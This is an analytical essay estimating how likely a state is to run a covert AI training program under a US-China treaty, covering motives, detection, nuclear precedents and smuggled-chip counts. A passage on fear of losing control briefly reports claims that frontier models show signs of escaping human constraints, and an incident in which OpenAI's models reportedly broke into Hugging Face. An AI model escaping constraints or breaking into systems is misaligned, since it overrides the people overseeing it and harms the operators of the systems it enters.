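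That 9% would be correct if the state did not know how good the inspectors were. A state responds to the detection probability it expects, while $m$ depends on the real one. A secret intelligence source therefore improves the search without lowering the prior. If inspectors exaggerate their abilities, the prior might fall even though the search is no better, at least until someone discovers the exaggeration.

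Deterrence also affects which secret programs states still attempt. A government that cheats under strong inspections probably has some reason to think it will avoid detection, such as an unusually good hiding place. If so, detection rates from practice exercises will overstate the chance of catching the programs that actually exist.

Historical base rates also depend on how closely states were monitored. The Soviet biological program ran under a treaty with no inspections. The rate of about 1% a year for hidden weapons under the bilateral treaties comes from governments that knew they were under satellite surveillance and, for some of those years, had inspectors on their territory. An estimator who starts from that rate should adjust only for the difference between those monitoring arrangements and the new ones.

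### What a state could gain

The largest part of $G$ is probably the hope of a decisive lead. Official writing in both countries treats AI as close to decisive. Yu (2026), the head of a Chinese state research institute, writes in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI") that progress in AI is necessary for winning the strategic initiative and for national rejuvenation. The essay appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In another Qiushi article, summarized by Trivium China (2026), Minister of State Security Chen Yixin lists the technology contest between great powers among six threats to China. Chen argues that the use of AI in the war on Iran shows its "tremendous impact" on future warfare.

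US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a paper in which the research organization RAND urges Washington to secure a geopolitical advantage while also building the technology to verify possible agreements. RAND does not speak for the government, but this combination fairly describes a state that wants to keep both options open.

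A lead could be worth more under a treaty than in an open race. Yu writes that leading Chinese developers can often catch up on key technologies within one or two product cycles, and that the cycles of top models have shrunk from months to weeks. A lead in such a race doesn't last long. If a treaty keeps the other side from advancing, a cheater's lead could last until someone discovers the cheating.

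A state may also cheat because it fears that the other side already does. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that if Beijing restrained its developers while believing that American laboratories were secretly advancing, it would have every reason to defect, and that the same goes for Washington. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss from being caught and the gain from a lead are both 10, so that cheating is worthwhile below a 50% chance of detection. Now suppose that being left behind by a cheating rival would mean a loss of 30, that a secret program would prevent this, and that the state thinks there is an even chance the rival is cheating. $G$ then rises by half of 30, from 10 to 25, and cheating is worthwhile below a 71% chance of detection.

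This may help explain Kaplow's finding that violations spread. It also means that if a search of American data centers found no secret training, and Beijing believed the result, the prior for a Chinese program would fall.

### Fear of losing control

A government that trains a model in secret takes on the risks the model itself poses and has fewer outside experts to check it. Fear of losing control of AI should therefore reduce $G$, and in 2026 that fear reached some official institutions.

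On November 16 Qiushi published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI improves very rapidly, it could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning 11 days later in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), so it was presumably deliberate.

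*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet. But there are reasons to limit how much this moves an estimate. The post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, and notes that it does not call for slowing down. The warning is also a small part of a long text. Qing Yuan spends more space on the gap between rich and poor countries and on fragmented institutions, and opposes imposing any single regulatory model. The essay's practical advice is to begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, which falls far short of letting foreign inspectors count chips.

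Other Chinese sources point in the same direction, with similar limits:

- President Xi Jinping called in July for measures "to forestall loss of control". The quotation comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects encouraging statements and leaves out discouraging ones.
- Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), discussed the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Zhong treats loss of control as a real risk, but insists that the answer is never to refuse to develop AI, and blames the American preference for leaving AI to the market.
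- The scientist Zeng Yi told People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to slow down slightly and make safety solid. Zeng wants an international body with real power to act, but does not set government policy.

By contrast, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and suspects that calls to slow AI are meant to hold China back.

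Fear of losing control of AI can make a secret program more or less attractive, depending on whose AI a government fears. A government that thinks any very capable model could escape, including its own, has less reason to start a secret program, but one that thinks the danger comes mainly from careless foreign companies may decide it should build very capable AI first. Zhong's criticism of the United States fits the second view at least as well as the first, so the fear of losing control supports only a modest reduction in the prior.

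### What a state could lose

For the United States and China, $L$ would include trade, reputation and whatever the treaty provides. Bessent has said that the United States wants to "de-risk, not to decouple" from China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments are discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American farm products, and a forum for investment disputes. A cheater could lose all of these. But losing tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods would do little to deter a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power, so the threat would have to extend to trade more broadly.

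Export controls weaken one obvious penalty for training in secret, which is cutting off access to chips. On the Monday the Qiushi essay appeared, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Bessent told CNBC that China had placed few orders even for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy with a license, because it is trying to build its own supply. Washington cannot threaten to cut off chips it already withholds or chips Beijing no longer wants. A treaty that relaxed the controls would give China something to lose again, but it would also give it more chips.

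Reputational damage is harder to estimate. China helped set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai this year and presents itself as a leader in governing the technology, so exposure would be embarrassing. But the Soviets built the Krasnoyarsk radar even though it was likely to be exposed. $L$ is the penalty a government actually expects, and that government may doubt that its trading partners would keep up sanctions for long.

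### Statements and conduct

Speeches about safety are weak evidence of motive because they are easy to make. When Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, he called on both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A Chinese government would say this whether it intended to honor a treaty or cheat, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An essay in Qiushi, the Party's own journal, is slightly better evidence than a diplomatic statement because the journal is written largely for Chinese officials.

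American statements are less consistent, and can be quoted to argue either that Washington would comply or that it would cheat. At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, according to jacquesthibs, Trump said that the two leaders had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". Earlier that month, Bessent had said that the countries should have no illusions about their differences, but he also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release.

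A government's actions are better evidence of its motives when they are expensive. Both governments have spent heavily on staying in the race or on slowing the other down, which suggests that they value a lead highly. But the same act often has more than one explanation. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The regulators might want to prevent misuse or to keep an advantage.

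None of this conduct breaks an agreement, since neither government has promised to stop. A state that races while no treaty exists could still comply with one that also binds its rival. Better evidence of whether a state would comply would be a step that a would-be cheater would be reluctant to take, such as opening a large data center to foreign inspectors before a treaty required it. Neither government has done that. They have agreed on an incident channel, but this is weaker evidence because a government with a covert program could use it as easily as one without.

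### How well motive has predicted nuclear programs

Nuclear weapons offer the best test of whether outsiders can work out a state's motives in advance. In 1996 the political scientist Scott Sagan set out three models of why states build the bomb. In the security model, they are responding to a threat they cannot meet any other way. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians push for the weapon because it serves their own interests. In the norms model, leaders seek or give up the weapon because of what it symbolizes about their country. Sagan argued that domestic politics explained India's 1974 test better than any new threat did, and that prestige mattered a great deal in France.

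The incentive condition fits the security model best, because it treats the state as one decision-maker with one $G$ and one $L$. A military laboratory might gain from a secret program that does the country as a whole more harm than good. An estimator who considers only the national interest will miss such programs, and many companies and ministries involved in AI have interests of their own.

Statistical studies tried to measure these motives across many countries. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way reported in 2004 that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they faced serious external threats, and less likely if they had a great-power protector or close ties to the world economy. Richer states were also more likely to try, up to a point. In the terms used here, threats raise $G$, a protector lowers it, and trade raises $L$. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, whose dataset Kaplow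 later used, found in 2007 that security concerns and technological capability helped explain which states began programs. They also found that NPT members were less likely to begin one.

These results describe the past better than they predict new cases. Mark Bell tested the proposed explanations in 2016 by fitting models to part of the data and predicting the rest. Only a minority of the variables were robust, and even fewer helped much in predicting the data left out of the fitting. Alexander Montgomery and Sagan had warned in 2009 that this research depended on disputed dates for secret programs and on crude measures of factors such as threat and prestige. With so few programs on record, recoding two or three of them can change a result.

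Forecasters who worked without statistics mostly expected too many nuclear powers. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975, six states had nuclear weapons, and India had tested a device. After that test, according to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the CIA judged that ten more countries had both the potential and the incentive to follow. Only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa went on to acquire weapons, so at least seven of the CIA's ten never did.

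The forecasts probably helped make themselves wrong. Bunk describes how, after India's test alarmed the major powers, the United States renewed its security guarantees to allies, the Soviet Union restrained its own allies, and the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed on controls. The guarantees lowered $G$ for the states that received them, and the export controls made a program harder to carry out. A 1974 forecast that held motives fixed could not allow for this response.

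During the same decades, outsiders missed or underestimated real programs. Israel secretly built a bomb by 1967, and Iraq, Libya and Syria later hid nuclear work from inspectors. These errors are compatible with the inflated forecasts, which were about how many states would get the bomb, while a prior for a covert program depends on how many try. Kaplow counts 16 states that tried, which is much closer to the pessimistic forecasts than the number of new nuclear powers is. Anyone estimating a prior for AI should be careful not to treat failed or abandoned programs as evidence that states lacked a motive.

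Low base rates explain some of the over-prediction. Suppose motive were a fairly good screen, flagging 90% of the NPT members that sought weapons and only 10% of the others. It would flag about 26 of the 187 members, including eight of the nine that had a program. A flag would multiply a state's odds of having a program by nine, but the probability would still be only 31%.

For an AI treaty between the United States and China, even a good screen would not add much. Each country sees the other as a serious threat and neither has a protector, so both would score high on the security measures, although their trade with each other would lower the estimate. The base rate for the bilateral treaties already comes from great-power rivals, so raising it because the parties are rivals would count the same motive twice. It makes more sense to adjust for what differs from the Cold War, such as the much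 larger trade between the parties or a stronger belief that a decisive lead is possible. A national government is free to make this adjustment, but it is disputed whether nuclear inspectors may judge intentions at all.

### Why refusing inspectors is weak evidence

A state may refuse inspections even if it does not intend to cheat, so refusal is often a poor reason for suspicion. Coe and Vaynman show that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal other things that a rival could use in a war or an arms race. Inspectors at a military base, for example, can learn how to attack it, and may include spies. If the need to catch cheating conflicts badly enough with the need to protect this information, no agreement will satisfy both sides, even when neither intends to cheat.

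Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War. According to them, it did this because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war in 2003. They find a similar problem between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could count without entering the other's territory.

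Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of a covert program when honest states also have reasons to refuse. Suppose a state with a covert program would refuse a certain inspection 90% of the time, and an honest state would refuse it 60% of the time. Refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a prior of 10% rises only to 14%. If honest states refused just 5% of the time, the ratio would be 18 and the same prior would rise to 67%. People who treat refusal as close to a confession are assuming that honest states rarely refuse.

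AI is probably closer to the first case. Almost all military technology has civilian uses too, but inspections are harder to agree on for some kinds than for others. One problem is that permitted and forbidden activities can look alike, so inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. Another is that a technology may be used across much of the economy and the armed forces, so close access exposes many unrelated secrets. Long-range missiles have neither problem to a severe degree. Nuclear technology has mainly the first, and because it has rather few uses, states have been able to tolerate intrusive inspections. Drones and cyber weapons have both, and states have failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology with both problems.

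AI computing seems to belong with drones and cyber weapons. The same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, and a single data center may hold commercial secrets, personal records and intelligence work. Even an honest government would have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from the software, and possibly out of the building.

A verifier can learn more from a refusal if the inspection it offers would expose little sensitive information. It might ask only to count the chips, or to install a sealed meter that reports a site's power use. Suppose honest states would refuse this 10% of the time and cheaters 60% of the time. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 and would raise a prior of 10% to 40%.

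## Capability and opportunity: how much computing power could be kept undeclared

A government with a motive to train AI in secret also needs enough chips. The number needed for a useful program is falling quickly, and estimates of how many a state could leave undeclared differ by a factor of five or more.

### How many chips a training run takes

An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. If a training run takes $C$ operations and a state has $N$ such chips, the run lasts

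$$t = \frac{C}{N \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \text{ seconds}$$

A training run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips, about 290 days on 10,000, and almost eight years on 1,000. Actual runs would take slightly longer, because these figures leave out breakdowns and restarts.

Anthropic's disclosures this month make $10^{26}$ operations a useful reference point. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders often overestimate the computing behind these models and that many single runs used far less than $10^{26}$, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes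 a rare disclosure of its loss curves"). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) points out that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training stage.

The word "most" may leave out the largest models. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 used $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 87 days. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next large run will take about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations. A state would need nearly 500,000 H100s to finish that run in 90 days. A program trying to match a good 2026 model therefore needs far fewer chips than one trying to lead in 2027.

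A program also needs computing power beyond its final run, because developers test ideas on smaller models first and some runs fail. If experiments and failed runs took four times as much computing as the final run, 100,000 chips would need about five months for the whole program, compared with 29 days for the final run alone. Kaplan describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress.

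### Why the requirement shrinks

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If the efficiency gain is $g$ a year, the number of chips needed for a fixed capability in a fixed time after $y$ years is

$$N(y) = \frac{N(0)}{g^{\,y}}$$

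The table applies this to a 90-day training run for a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today. It includes a slower rate of threefold a year because a treaty that restricted AI research would probably slow the improvement. The power figures assume that 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts.

| Years from now | H100s needed, sixfold a year | Power, sixfold a year | H100s needed, threefold a year |
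|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32 MW | 32,000 |
| 1 | 5,400 | 5.4 MW | 10,700 |
| 2 | 890 | 0.9 MW | 3,600 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.15 MW | 1,200 |

At the faster rate, the site drops below 10,000 H100s in about eight months, and at the slower rate in about 13. Satellite images become unreliable below roughly that size, although Koopmanschap and Barten think intelligence agencies may do better. The same search that would find most programs this year could therefore miss most programs with the same aim two years later.

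A covert program may not get the full benefit of these improvements, since it has to learn about them first. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, would make all AI research public. *AI 2040* acknowledges that new architectures and training methods would then also reach any hidden program directly. It expects other advances, such as large collections of training tasks or designs that fit the software closely to the hardware, to spread less easily, so a hidden team would have to rebuild them itself.

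The table also assumes that a cheater's goal stays fixed. If declared developers keep improving their models under the agreement, a model that was impressive in 2026 will be worth little by 2029, and a cheater will need a more capable one. If the agreement stops that improvement, the goal stays the same and the computing power required falls as the table shows. A strict treaty therefore gives a cheater more to gain and, over time, reduces the size of the smallest useful program.

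If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a state under a fixed ceiling of $10^{26}$ operations could legally train a model in 2027 that would have broken the limit in 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement would have to keep lowering its ceiling to cover the same dangerous capabilities. With each reduction, some smaller collections of chips become possible violations.

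Some readers took Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news for compute-based agreements. backslashN suggested that unmonitored computing might already be close to dangerous, and another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as its designers had hoped. The disclosure seems to justify a real but limited update. Nesov had previously guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which now looks at least three times too high for several of them. At a rate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year, a threefold error equals about seven months. Every date in a verification plan therefore arrives that much earlier, which is a setback for a plan meant to last a decade but does not by itself make it unworkable.

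### Which states could do it

States fall roughly into three groups, according to how much outside help a program that matters would take.

The United States and China could each run a clandestine training program without another country's help. Both have leading AI developers, companies that design AI chips, and factories that make them. *Introducing Plan A* names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. China is less self-sufficient, since much of its computing power still comes from foreign chips.

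A second group of countries could run a program if someone supplied what they lack. It includes Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, each of which controls an essential part of the supply chain but not all of it. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Britain, France, Japan, Israel, India, Russia and the richer Gulf states also belong in this group, because they have engineers, money or spare electricity but would have to buy the chips. Buying tens of thousands of chips creates a record in another country, so a country that needs help is less likely to start a program and more likely to be detected if it does.

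Most other states could not run a program that matters today. They lack both the engineers and the chips, and few could assemble a team without other governments noticing.

Any such sorting holds only for a particular date, because the cost of a given capability falls quickly. In smuggling cases collected by Epoch AI, a research organization, the manufacturer's price of the chips was roughly $25,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 32,000 chips in the first row of the table would cost about $800 million. If the cost falls sixfold a year, the same capability would take about $22 million of hardware two years later, which many universities could afford. By then the main obstacle for a middle-sized country would be a lack of expertise.

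The prior that at least one state runs a clandestine program also rises with the number of capable states. If the prior for each state is 0.5% a year, the combined yearly prior is about 1% for two states and about 9.5% for 20. The 9.5% figure is too high if the newcomers have less to gain than the great powers, which seems likely, but a prior estimated in 2026 will still go out of date as more states become capable.

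### The world's chips and their owners

For the two great powers, then, capability hardly reduces the prior. Opportunity is the remaining factor, and one way to estimate it is to count all the AI chips in the world and subtract those that somebody can account for.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which cover 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. These counts appear to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI elsewhere puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at about 3%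 of the world total.

The method is simple and covers every country, but its last step is a judgment rather than a count. According to the same paper, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most are presumably in ordinary use at companies too small for a researcher to have noticed.

Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't establish where the chip is. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers, which covers only very large sites, identified the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips. An inspectorate with legal powers could locate many more by questioning the owners of the 15.7 million chips, but some of the answers could be false.

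This matters most for an American program, which would not need smuggled chips. If American companies owned 10 million of the traced chips, a 1% error in their declarations would hide 100,000, enough for $10^{26}$ operations in a month. A Chinese verifier would have to find a small discrepancy in a very large stock, whereas an American verifier checking China has a smaller stock to examine, but some of it was smuggled in with false records or none.

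### How many chips were smuggled to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI reached this number by combining two estimates. One starts outside China, with a database of alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The model lowers that total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median result is about 530,000.

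The other approach starts with the market inside China, where journalists have interviewed dealers and seen contracts. It multiplies the number of sellers, estimated at 38 to 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. Its median estimate is about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

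Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate owner and reach a user, so the two approaches should give similar answers, and they do. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring because both ranges are so wide. Epoch AI's combined range is narrower than either, partly because averaging two uncertain estimates narrows the spread, but the added precision is real only if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

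The most important input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a low end of 10%. It gives the high end as 80% in one place and 60% in another. Dividing the number of detected chips by this share, $d$, gives an estimate of the total, just as it does for treaty violations, and the result is just as sensitive to $d$. If 200,000 detected chips did reach China, a detection rate of 80% implies a total of 250,000, while a rate of 10% implies two million. Epoch AI says the evidence cannot settle which is closer.

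Two cases also dominate the database. Allegations about servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro account for half the total, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, accounts for another 39%. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case describe $2.5 billion of diverted servers. They explicitly place only $510 million worth in China, but seem to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion went there.

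The Megaspeed evidence has become less clear since Epoch AI published its estimate in April. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of its 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia reported visiting said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia's second count is right, the alleged total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000. Epoch AI's median would fall by less, because the estimate already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

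Other cases could raise the total again. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that the businesswoman Alice Huang, who worked for Megaspeed, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relies on two people who know her, and nobody has established how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases. The Supermicro story can at least be checked against electricity capacity. The Thai company that reportedly received the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run them, and Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred megawatts in all, so it is hard to see how the servers could have stayed there.

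*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, counts only chips that official documents name. Chinese procurement records for July 2025 to January 2026 show universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Trade data for 2023 to 2025 show 50 diverted shipments worth a total of about $13.4 million, which would be some 540 chips at around $25,000 each. The two counts together are roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median.

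Both could be right despite the gap. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because they include only transactions in which someone wrote down the name of a restricted product. The documents are good evidence that smuggling takes place and that institutions with ties to the Chinese defense industry have bought some of the chips, but they provide very little evidence of how many chips are smuggled.

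The table compares the broader estimates. Epoch AI's report also describes the two earlier ones, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

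These three studies share much of their evidence, so an estimator who treated their agreement as independent confirmation would end up far too confident. The ChinaTalk estimate starts from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed the structure of its market model from CNAS.

China's total computing power is uncertain even before counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that published estimates vary widely and therefore recommends that the US government set up its own monitoring. Without a reliable total, a verifier cannot calculate the number of undeclared chips by subtracting the declared ones. China's domestically produced chips make the total harder to estimate because no foreign seller has a record of them.

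### Rented and licensed chips

Smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. Grunewald calculates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to what China has at home.

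Renting chips is generally legal, and the chips stay in a data center that has an owner and an address. In a country that has signed the agreement, inspectors could ask the owner what the customer is running, so rented chips there are a poor basis for a covert program. An estimator should leave rented chips out of the undeclared stock but check which host countries have signed, because inspectors may not be able to question owners in countries outside the agreement.

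Licensed sales are easier to trace. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that American rules would allow the sale of about 890,000 advanced chips to China. Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 H200s have arrived in mainland China since December 2025. The difference of about 850,000 represents permitted sales that have not happened, so those chips should not be counted as missing. If China did buy them, its total computing power would rise, but so would the share that a foreign company could trace.

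### What China could hold back from a deal

Chips smuggled in 2025 matter to a future verifier only if China leaves them out of its declarations. In *AI 2040*'s supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project tried to estimate directly how much computing power China could keep undeclared. The supplement assumes that a competent Chinese effort begins setting chips aside one year before the deal, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It estimates with 80% confidence that such an effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation".

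In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median for a secret project has been 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the world total. *Introducing Plan A* reports a hidden share of 1.5%, which would be three million H100-equivalents, twice the group's median. That is slightly above the top of the range, so it is better to read it as a cautious planning figure than as a best guess.

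The scenario gives the covert project only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the median. One author has explained that the median, 1.5 million, does not account for detection. This could explain the difference if larger projects are more likely to be caught, since undetected projects would then tend to be smaller. Suppose that China is equally likely to try to hide 0.5 million, 1.5 million or 2.8 million, and that the United States would detect these attempts 30%, 70% and 90% of the time, respectively. The median attempt is then 1.5 million, but 64% of the undetected projects have only 0.5 million. A government might also choose to hide less than it could. Either way, someone who starts from the lower figure has already allowed for some detection and should not adjust for it again.

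The estimate covers only what a state could do if it tried, not whether it would want to. It also depends heavily on its conditions. A less competent United States would raise it, and a surprise deal would lower it because China would not have had a year to prepare. "Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard, and a diversion that fell short of it could still leave American analysts with strong suspicions.

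The smuggling figures allow a rough check on the AI Futures Project's range. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. If that share were the same in 2029, they would amount to six million H100-equivalents, and China could reach the 1.5 million median by leaving a quarter of them undeclared. That seems possible but difficult, since many of the chips would be in commercial data centers whose owners, customers and staff know about them. The comparison therefore gives some support to the range, but it assumes a constant 3% only for simplicity. The share could rise or fall, since smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, but the authorities have since disrupted several large operations.

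Even the bottom of the range is far more than a training run requires. With 200,000 H100-equivalents, a state could reach $10^{26}$ operations in about two weeks. Anyone who accepts the estimate should give China at least a 90% chance of being able to gather that many chips, so a lack of chips would barely lower the prior for a program of that size.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless calculates that a hidden project would take more than a decade to become dangerous, by which it means giving China a decisive advantage. That is a higher bar than training a model above the limit, which a covert project with 500,000 chips could do within a week. Such a project would have only 0.25% of the world's computing power, and about 0.5% of what the declared projects use for AI research, so it could still fall far behind in discovering how to build much better models. People who disagree about China's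 capability may therefore just have different programs in mind.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory onward, they need to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement begins. They consider such tracking feasible today because so few factories can make advanced chips, and a covert one would be too large and complex to build. A hidden project would then have to rely on aging hardware. The weak point is the period before the agreement takes effect, because long negotiations would give both governments time to set chips aside.

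*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, predicts that China would try to keep up with American laboratories by concentrating its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more, which are difficult to hide. But it also predicts that China would keep outsiders uncertain about its real strength, which would make a false declaration harder to recognize. Both forecasts are about an open race, and a government that planned to cheat on a treaty would have less reason to concentrate its chips.

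### What smuggling shows about a treaty

The smuggling figures record violations of American export rules, which China never agreed to and regards as an attempt to hold it back, so they are not a record of cheating. Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips is not illegal inside China. Dealers there advertise them, and one newspaper counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces.

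Like other conduct before a treaty exists, smuggling is weak evidence of motive. If 95% of future cheaters and 80% of future compliers would tolerate or encourage smuggling, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and a prior of 10% rises to just under 12%. These percentages are guesses, but smuggling could justify a large change only if very few future compliers would tolerate or encourage it. It should not be counted in the base rate alongside the Soviet biological weapons program, which broke a promise Moscow had made.

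Smuggling is much more informative about opportunity. Buyers in China obtained hundreds of thousands of advanced chips while the United States was trying to stop them, so a covert supply is possible in practice. A program would need only a small part of that supply. Ten percent of Epoch AI's median estimate is 66,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform $10^{26}$ operations in 44 days.

The New York Times reported on November 21 that China's Ministry of State Security has spent at least two years helping Chinese companies get around the export controls. The reporters, Chris Buckley and Julian Barnes, interviewed serving and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe (Faisal, *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign*, 2026). A working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, leads the effort, which includes helping companies smuggle chips (The Hitavada, *China's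 spy agency made advanced AI chips priority*, 2026). Chen has openly described resistance to Western technology restrictions as an important responsibility of the ministry (Deccan Chronicle, *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority*, 2026).

If the report is accurate, China has an organization with experience moving chips covertly and direct access to a minister. Private smugglers work for profit and might stop if a treaty made the trade illegal at home, but a ministry could continue on orders. This is a reason to estimate the opportunity for a state program as somewhat greater than the smuggling totals alone would indicate.

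The account also warrants caution because it relies on unnamed officials, some from governments that compete with China. Beijing has dismissed related espionage allegations as "pure fabrication". An earlier article in the same newspaper traced about $3.6 billion of Chinese government money through companies linked to Alice Huang's family or associates, some of it for data centers that received Nvidia chips. The research behind that article did not establish that the Chinese military had used the data centers' computing power. None of these reports describes a hidden training program.

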